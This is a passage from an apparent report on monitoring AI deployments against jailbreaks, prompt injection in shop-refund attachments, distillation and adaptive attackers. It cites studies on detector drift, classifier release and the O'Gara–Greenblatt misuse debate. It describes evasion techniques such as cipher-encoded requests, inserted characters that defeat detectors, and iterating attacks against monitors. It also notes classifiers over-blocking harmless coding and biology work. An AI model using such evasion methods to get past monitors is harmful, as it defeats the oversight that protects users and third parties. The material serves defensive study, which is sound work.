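| Guard with examples | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on variants than text patterns |
| Defensive suffix | Adds text to the prompt to neutralise the attack | Gained little from extra examples |

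The benchmark used six jailbreaking strategies against three models, each with a classifier screening its input. For every strategy, the team tested the defences on new harmful requests and on an unseen variant of the strategy. For example, a defence might learn from requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then be tested on requests in Morse code. The team also measured how often each defence refused harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

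After training on one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of the variants more than 15-fold, while barely increasing refusals of harmless prompts. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded against a guard fine-tuned without them, compared with about 1.3% against one fine-tuned on the full set.

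A 15-fold reduction may not stop someone who keeps trying. A variant that worked half the time before the repair would still work about 3% of the time after it. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 96% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The team also chose its variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the defence works may design new attacks around it.

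The method also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that defenders could recognise a jailbroken answer after the user had received it. Noticing it then may be acceptable if each success costs $50, but it would be too late if a single answer helped someone build a weapon. They accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

Developers have since tried to anticipate how attackers will adapt. OpenAI, for example, has run automated attacks on its own browser agent. Before releasing Astra, it reran all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing to check that its safeguards still covered them, then started a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. It also has a team on call day and night to investigate new findings. This approach tests adaptation better than a fixed set of variants does, but it covers only the methods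 that OpenAI's own attackers and testers can find.

### Retraining every week

A classifier that works today will miss more attacks as methods change. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts and did not update it afterward. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The study covers February to December 2023. Its 19,650 harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations, but most of its roughly 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. The team took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users shared and rated them, and sampled about 3,000 prompts according to each template's popularity and recent votes. The data therefore represents ordinary use realistically but only estimates which attacks people were using each week.

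People labelled the first month of prompts. After that, the detector labelled each week's new prompts, and the team retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with human labels every week did no better. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could recognise almost all of the next week's.

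The danger of training a detector on its own labels is that if it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, its next version will learn to do the same. Starting with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%, and one retrained with human labels missed 0.2%.

False alarms could cause even more trouble in a real service. About one prompt in six in the study was a jailbreak, so nearly everything the detector labelled as an attack was one. Attacks on the shop are far rarer, so at the same 0.1% false positive rate, over 90% of the detector's new attack examples would be false alarms. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, but one who did could feed it misleading examples. A company that retrains this way should have people check a sample of the labels,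 especially the attacks, before using them.

Piet and colleagues developed a separate method for finding jailbreaks unlike any the detector has seen. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak works for many harmful requests:

1. A moderation tool picks out prompts that produced a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
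4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

The variety of harms matters because a prompt written for one purpose may produce the same harmful answer whatever request the system inserts. The new method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector did better on familiar attacks, but it caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods missing from its training data, while the new method caught 51% and 79%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the new method to flag possible new attacks for analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to retrain a detector automatically.

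The shop could adapt the idea to suspicious attachments by adding each one, in its test system, to ten claims that the assistant normally refuses. If the assistant starts approving those claims, the attachment probably contains an attack, whatever its wording.

### Releasing a repair safely

A new detection rule can cause an outage if it blocks honest users. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tries to release new detections quickly without disrupting its customers.

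Every night, the system collects new research papers and security reports and scores each threat from 0 to 5. The score is a weighted average in which the attack technique and the credibility of the source count twice as much as the models affected and the ease of the attack. Analysts review the most urgent threats. If a threat has recognisable wording, they write a signature, a rule that searches for particular text patterns. The system also generates examples of the attack to train a more general classifier, which takes longer to release.

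Signatures are quick to write and their effects are easy to predict. For the refund attack, one might flag attachments that contain both "refund" and "already approved". An attacker could evade it by rewording the text, so the signature is mainly a stopgap until the classifier is ready. Classifiers can be evaded too. Swanda and colleagues cite work by Hackett and colleagues in which inserting special characters defeated many prominent detection systems, in some cases every time.

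Cisco tests each new signature on all the prompts in its database and compares the results with those of the previous signature set. This shows which harmless prompts the new signature would have blocked. Cisco then moves the signature to a test environment, where the full detection system scans a large collection of prompts again, and finally releases it to customers in stages.

Releasing a new classifier takes days to weeks. After testing it on stored prompts, Cisco runs it in shadow mode, where it examines live traffic and records its decisions but blocks nothing. Suppose the shop's current classifier flags 0.1% of requests and a new one flags 0.3%. In an hour of shadow mode, the new one would flag about 125 of roughly 42,000 requests, and the old one about 42. Staff could read the extra 83 before any customer noticed a change.

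Cisco installs each new version alongside the old one, which it leaves unchanged, and moves customers across gradually, so engineers can move them back at once if something goes wrong. This approach is sensible, but Swanda and colleagues do not report how many attacks the system stopped, how long a typical signature took to release or how many false alarms the process prevented.

### The price of a quick fix

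Anthropic had to repair Fable 5 under much more pressure, because the model stayed offline until the US government lifted its export controls. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

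The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When the classifier blocked a request, the user received a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually meant a worse answer rather than none. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions.

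Blocking the technique without also blocking honest programmers was hard because their requests look so similar to attackers'. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-5.6* that defending a system involves much of the same work as attacking it. Anthropic had also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards in September, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, although it still may not write code to exploit them. Anthropic now allows much of what the June classifier was built to stop. That supports its argument that the original jailbreak was minor, and suggests that the repair burdened honest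 users while doing little to prevent serious attacks.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

Narrowing a broad classifier takes more care than building one in a hurry. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update two months later that let more of them through. Staff rewrote the rules for which subjects the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts for comments. They then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the updated system passed about 85% fewer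 biology questions to a weaker model.

A team that releases an emergency classifier should set a date to review it and save a sample of the requests it blocks. Otherwise, engineers may forget about the extra refusals once the attack is over.

### A classifier or a refund check

Some fixes work no matter what the attacker writes. Distillers had been extracting Claude's private reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made it impossible for new API accounts to do both. Anthropic can enforce this without judging anyone's intentions, but the change will break a few customers' legitimate software, so it won't apply to existing accounts until Anthropic releases future models.

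The shop has a similar choice. It could train a classifier to recognise attachments that claim a refund has been approved, or it could make the payment software check every refund against the shop's own records. Suppose the log shows that each of the attacker's 46 accounts placed one small order and then claimed on it repeatedly. The payment software could refuse to pay unless:

- the order belongs to the customer who is signed in;
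- the shop has not already refunded it;
- the refund is no more than the customer paid;
- the money goes back to the card that paid for the order;
- any special approval appears in the staff's own records.

The software should mark the order as refunded in the same operation that releases the money. Otherwise, an attacker could send two claims at once, and both could pass the check before either refund was recorded.

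| | New classifier | Check in the payment software |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The wording of messages and attachments | Orders, accounts, cards and approvals |
| Time to release | Days to weeks | Perhaps a day or two |
| Loss if the same attack continues | $4,320 a day, if it misses 1% | At most one refund per order, up to the price paid |
| Loss if the attacker rewords the text | $43,200 a day, if it then misses 10% | No change |
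| Honest customers affected | About 29 a day, if it flags 1% of their claims | Those with unusual claims, such as an expired card |
| Hidden text with another purpose | May catch it | Does nothing |

The payment check is the better repair for this attack, and it is also easier to test. If a classifier blocks 300 replayed attacks in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would let through 86 refunds a day at the attacker's usual pace. To be reasonably confident of losing less than one refund a day, the shop would need about 26,000 replays without a failure. The payment check always returns the same result for the same records, so engineers can test each rule with a few well-chosen cases.

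The check doesn't verify that a parcel arrived broken, so each of the 46 accounts could still claim once on its own order and keep the goods, as dishonest customers could before the shop had an AI model. The check also wouldn't stop an attacker from using hidden text to get other customers' addresses from the assistant. To prevent that, the shop should make the order database return only the signed-in customer's orders. A classifier is still worth adding later for attacks that rules like these don't cover, and the shop can run it in shadow mode until then.

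Before switching the refund tool back on, the engineers should run the new check on the past month's roughly 86,400 honest refunds. If the check would have refused 400 of them, the engineers should find out why. For example, some customers may have had two broken items in one order, and others may have replaced their cards. The shop can send these cases to staff instead of refusing them.

The shop should keep its refund alerts and the limit on each card for the first few days, and log every claim that the new check refuses. A sudden rise in refusals would probably mean that the attacker had come back. The engineers could learn from the new attachments what else the attacker was trying, without the shop paying any refunds.

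## Is this monitoring over-engineering?

A payment check that engineers can write in a day or two stops the refund attack more reliably than a classifier would. One could fairly ask whether the shop needed the alerts, stored messages and on-call staff at all. Security specialists have made versions of this complaint for more than twenty years, and some of it is right, particularly for companies whose models can't do much damage.

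### Limits instead of alarms

The most persuasive argument that monitoring is over-engineering is that strict permissions and spending caps make detection redundant. If the payment software cannot pay out more than a set amount, losses stop at that amount whether or not anyone notices the attack. The cap works even when nobody is on duty, and an attacker cannot get past it by changing the wording of a prompt.

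Several specialists prioritize limits on what an AI system can do. OpenAI's Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to build the controls that a human employee would face in the same job. For example, when software in ChatGPT detects that the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) says that guardrails, the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are "not first-order security controls" and that attackers can get past every one. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, sees no point in guardrails on a chatbot without tools, because a user who wants harmful text can get it from the same model elsewhere. Schulhoff ran a prompt-injection competition that collected over 600,000 attacks,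 and now sells security training.

None of them concludes that companies should stop monitoring. Schulhoff calls observability, the ability to see what a system is doing, "very important and useful". No named person seems to argue outright that limits make detection redundant, though a manager with a tight budget could naturally conclude this.

Research on timing supports limiting what agents can do as a defence against prompt injection. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 conversations involving AI agents. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent carried out the attacker's goal. This window was typically two messages long in prompt injections. In attacks that a user spread over a conversation, the window was typically ten messages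 long, and every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm within it, even though the best ones were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. An alarm can't recall an email that has already been sent, so a rule against emailing strangers has the advantage of not depending on timing. A language model wrote the agents' side of these conversations, so the window in real attacks may differ.

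However, a cap has to leave room for legitimate refunds. Ordinary trade would use up a $1,000 daily cap on all refunds in ten minutes, so the shop would need a narrower cap, such as $1,000 a day across all accounts less than a week old. A cap on refunds also doesn't protect customers' addresses.

### When monitoring pays for itself

Suppose the shop's monitoring costs $100,000 a year, mostly in staff time. By the earlier loss formula, a refund attack that nobody notices for a day costs $432,000. With monitoring and an automatic limit, it costs about $6,200. The break-even point is therefore:

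$432,000 − $6,200 = $425,800 saved per attack

$100,000 ÷ $425,800 ≈ 0.23 attacks a year

Monitoring pays for itself if the shop expects more than about one such attack every four years.

Now suppose all the attacker's accounts are new and the $1,000 cap on new accounts is in place. At $300 a minute, the attacker reaches the cap in under four minutes. Staff don't recognise the attack until minute 20, so monitoring saves no money on the first day. It may save some later, because the attacker can come back every morning.

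| Situation | Loss without monitoring | Loss with monitoring | Attacks a year that justify $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack that nobody notices for a day | $432,000 | $6,200 | 0.23 |
| Fast attack that an accountant stops after three hours | $54,000 | $6,200 | 2.1 |
| One false refund every ten minutes for a day | $7,200 | $150 | 14 |
| $1,000 daily cap, attack lasts one day | $1,000 | $1,000 | No number is enough |
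| $1,000 daily cap, attack lasts 30 days | $30,000 | $1,000 | 3.4 |

False alarms raise the threshold. If the refund tool shuts off by mistake once a day and each shutoff costs $100, the extra $36,500 a year raises the first figure from 0.23 to 0.32.

The shop doesn't know how often attackers will try this, so it should buy the cheapest protection first. The cap takes an engineer a few days. An automatic message to a named person whenever refunds reach the cap costs almost nothing more and could cut a 30-day loss to one day. The message is also needed because an attacker who uses up the cap each morning stops honest new customers from getting refunds for the rest of the day. With both in place, the full $100,000 is hard to justify by refund fraud alone. The shop would need another reason, such as protecting the customer records that the assistant can read.

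### Who will read the alerts

A small team can't staff a monitoring centre. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, made a similar complaint about intrusion detection systems in June 2003. Its objections included the work of monitoring and responding, false alarms and missed attacks. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, quotes its analyst Richard Stiennon calling the systems "a market failure". Gartner expected them to be obsolete by 2005 and told companies to buy good firewalls instead. Marty Roesch, who wrote the popular detection program Snort, defended the technology in eWeek's *Snort Author Stands by IDS* (2003).

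The complaint has held up better than the forecast. According to Dark Reading, Gartner's full report had the milder title "Intrusion Detection Should Be a Function, Not a Product". In a later article, quoted by TaoSecurity (2003), Gartner told companies to keep detecting intrusions but to stop buying stand-alone systems for it. Rapid7 (2014), a security company with an interest in the advice, reports that by 2014 another Gartner analyst was recommending that companies move money from some preventive tools into detection and response, because the older tools could not recognise attacks that nobody had seen before.

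A small team can follow the advice in that title. Three people can answer a phone alert from the payment software when refunds reach the cap, even though they couldn't read a thousand false alarms a day. Some detectors also raise few enough false alarms for a small team to check. The activation probe built by Alfano and colleagues flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At that rate, a company with 200 harmless sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day.

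Automatic suspension can limit losses overnight, when no staff are on duty. If the refund tool shuts off at 2am and stays off until staff arrive at 8am, about 720 honest customers have to wait. At the earlier estimate of $5 per delay, that costs $3,600, while six more hours of the attack would cost $108,000.

### Relying on the provider

The shop might also assume that its provider already watches for attacks. No prominent writer seems to defend this position outright, although Schulhoff comes close by arguing that only AI labs can prevent their models from producing harmful information. That argument is a good reason not to pay for a second filter for harmful text.

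Refund fraud is different because the provider can't tell whether a parcel was broken or how many refunds a card has already received. OpenAI doesn't encourage customers to rely on it to catch this kind of fraud. Its *Safety in building agents* warns developers that agents can still be tricked even with the recommended protections, and advises care over what agents can access. Blue41, which develops anomaly detection for AI agents, describes an email comment that a text filter would pass as safe but that changes how an assistant sorts messages. The comment is harmful only because of that assistant's own sorting rules. Blue41 has a commercial interest in arguing that text filters can miss such attacks, but the shop's case supports the argument, because the message classifier missed the fraud.

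### The O'Gara–Greenblatt exchange

If models reliably refused to help attackers, there would be much less to monitor, so perhaps the effort should go into making them refuse. The researchers Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt debated a version of this question when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. They focused on catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

O'Gara argued for more work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Developers had trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers could still get round the training. Researchers had written thousands of papers on the problem in a decade, but new attacks had defeated most of the defences. O'Gara thought monitoring didn't remove the need for robustness, because an attacker may be able to fool the monitor too.

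Greenblatt replied that a company serving a model online could probably manage without a breakthrough in robustness. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt mostly wrote, sets out the plan for biology:

1. Remove dangerous biology from the main model's training data, and offer it only through a separate model.
2. Require users of that model to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and charge them perhaps five times the normal price.
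3. Check requests and answers with several different monitoring models.
4. Have experts read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 1% of the total.
5. Ban anyone they catch attempting misuse, and refer suspected terrorists to the FBI.

The plan assumes that a terrorist who isn't an expert would need hundreds of answers. A monitor that catches each harmful request only 5% of the time would then almost certainly catch at least one. The attacker also couldn't practise, because the first failure could lead to a ban and a criminal investigation. Greenblatt thought monitoring for cybercrime could be less strict, because the harm depends on the number of requests. Keeping criminals below 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the damage under $100 million.

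O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that its cost depends on how robust the automatic monitors are. Suppose people read every query from a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who sends 300 a month. At 15 seconds each, that takes 1.25 hours and costs $6.25 at $5 an hour, almost a third of the $20 subscription. Automatic monitors would cut that cost by 99% if they reliably cleared 99% of queries, but not if attackers could fool them. Greenblatt answered that the monitors could miss most harmful requests and still catch the person making them.

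The dispute was therefore about whether attackers could learn to fool all the monitors before losing their accounts, and how many answers they would need. Greenblatt acknowledged that the plan would be weaker if a model could give dangerous help in fewer than about 30 answers. O'Gara noted that nobody had publicly tested such a system.

### How the premises have held up

Some models have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreak times for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies, who works at the institute, attributes this to engineering investment. Differences in capability explained only about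 a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance, so developers can't count on smarter models to be harder to jailbreak.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it costs to jailbreak four leading models with the same automated attacks. It looked for a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, and broke Grok's hacking safeguards for $24. Even $14,000 is not much for organised criminals, since the refund attacker would steal that much in 47 minutes.

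FAR.AI tested each model together with its safeguards, which can include filters and monitors, so these results aren't evidence for robust models over monitoring. O'Gara was right that monitors need to be robust, and Greenblatt was right that a company can protect a model that isn't robust on its own.

Parts of Greenblatt's plan are now common practice, including layered monitors, bans and passing suspicious requests to a weaker model. Identity checks have lagged behind, and the strict version of the plan remains largely untested. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that tracking each user's requests over time was a promising defence, but this requires each user to keep a stable identity. The reseller network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts could replace each one that Anthropic banned. In June 2026, Anthropic also couldn't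 tell which Fable users were foreign nationals, which suggests it had not checked most users' passports.

Large hacking operations still take many requests, but that no longer guarantees the defender much time. Anthropic describes suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Such agents probably make thousands of model calls, which gives monitors many chances to catch them. But if a person has to confirm the alert and doesn't get to it until after the weekend, the attackers may already have finished.

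Smaller attacks may need very little help. Brown and colleagues cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, not how to build a bomb. A monitor that flagged such questions would also flag many from hunters and people planning parties.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains some of the best evidence that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. It describes a Russian-linked espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, then prepared it for use. In the past, each new detection forced attackers to spend time on new tools. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get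 round detections faster than defenders can produce them. That qualification is appropriate because the report doesn't say how long each round took.

This only partly carries over to model monitoring. Attackers can buy a security product and test malware against their own copy in private. A provider's monitor runs on the provider's servers, so testing it directly means sending requests that the provider can log. The provider can also wait before acting on an alert, so that the attacker doesn't know which request triggered it. But a monitor that blocks requests immediately gives the attacker feedback, and someone with thousands of accounts can lose a few and keep going. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that judges similar requests together, without access to account information. The defence cut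 one automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

The espionage group also used Claude to find and change the parts of its malware that security products had detected. Its method for evading antivirus software therefore passed through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but only after the group had used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

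Avoiding detection can also reduce what attackers gain. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated distillation campaigns in real chat traffic and tested a monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually coordinated questions. In 17 weeks of held-out traffic, the monitor caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Khilar also trained a small model on the answers from each campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

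Khilar calls such monitoring "a filter, not a wall". No detector worked reliably when the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer. At a provider with ten million accounts, 2.5% would be 250,000 accounts, far more than in any campaign Anthropic has disclosed. The method was more useful for extending an investigation. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might find from payment records, it identified nearly all the others, though under idealised settings. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons across accounts probably still detect distillation only in hindsight. Late detection can still end a campaign that would otherwise run for months, but it would do little against an attack that takes an hour.

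*Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, by Bianco, an engineer at Cisco's security research group, draws a different lesson from fast, adaptable attackers. It recommends automating investigations, authorising responses in advance and designing systems to contain attacks that are too fast for either. Cisco sells products for this, but the refund attack also supports the advice. An attacker who can reword messages indefinitely still has to steal more slowly to avoid triggering an alert on total refunds.

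### Models that nobody can watch

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests. Greenblatt says the plan does nothing about this. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, rated the open-weight model GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 for capability. On F5's security index, where higher is safer, GLM-5.2 scored about 47 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 93. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

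This makes little difference to the shop. An attacker can use a private model to write better messages, but that model can't issue refunds or read orders at the shop. The attack still has to go through the shop's assistant and payment software, where the shop can log it.

The objection is stronger against providers that monitor for harm to third parties. Their monitoring only denies attackers the help a provider's model offers beyond the best model they can run unmonitored. If a closed model is much better at hacking, monitoring it could give defenders months to repair software. Once open-weight models catch up, banned users can switch to them. But not all attackers switch as soon as they can. The criminals in Anthropic's September report stole keys to use Claude, although capable open-weight models were already available. They evidently thought Claude's abilities or convenience were worth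 the risk of being caught.

### How much monitoring is enough

The right amount depends mainly on what the model can do and who would bear the loss. These are reasonable minimums for three common cases:

| | Internal chatbot without tools | Agent that can spend money | Frontier model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Staff login, monthly spending cap | Caps on each order, card and day; human approval above a set amount | Rate limits; identity checks for the most dangerous abilities |
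| Records | Who used it, when and how much | Every tool call, with the documents and approval behind it | Requests and answers for a limited period, and links between accounts |
| Alerts | Unusual spending | A cap reached, unusual totals, a nightly mismatch | Classifiers on requests and answers, activation probes, comparisons across accounts |
| Response | IT staff in working hours | Automatic suspension, then a named person or deputy | Investigators on duty day and night |
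| What it can do without | Message classifiers and overnight cover | Activation probes and efforts to identify the attacker | Checks on each customer's own business rules |

The main risks to the internal chatbot are a stolen key and staff pasting in secrets. A spending cap limits the cost of a stolen key, and storing less text limits the damage from pasted secrets. The company should reconsider its monitoring as soon as someone connects the chatbot to internal files. If the chatbot can read salary records, it should open only those that the person asking is already allowed to see.

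For the agent that can spend money, the limits in the payment software come first, and the alerts tell staff when someone is testing those limits. Suppose the limits and alerts together cost the shop $10,000 in the first year and cut the loss in a day-long attack from $432,000 to $1,000. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack that year is above about 2%. The shop can add a message classifier later if its logs show attacks that the limits don't stop.

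A frontier provider can't use the same break-even calculation, because much of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. For example, Anthropic's accounts would not include the harm to the French retail chain that criminals attacked with a stolen AI key. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for frontier providers, based entirely on defences that other developers already use, but it covers the attacks a model should withstand and is not a full monitoring plan.

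Greenblatt's proposal includes a more direct test of the whole system. Experts in biology and in jailbreaking try to make about 50 varied harmful requests, and the provider passes only if it is very likely to catch the experts before they finish. They should know in general terms how the monitoring works, since a serious attacker would find that out too.
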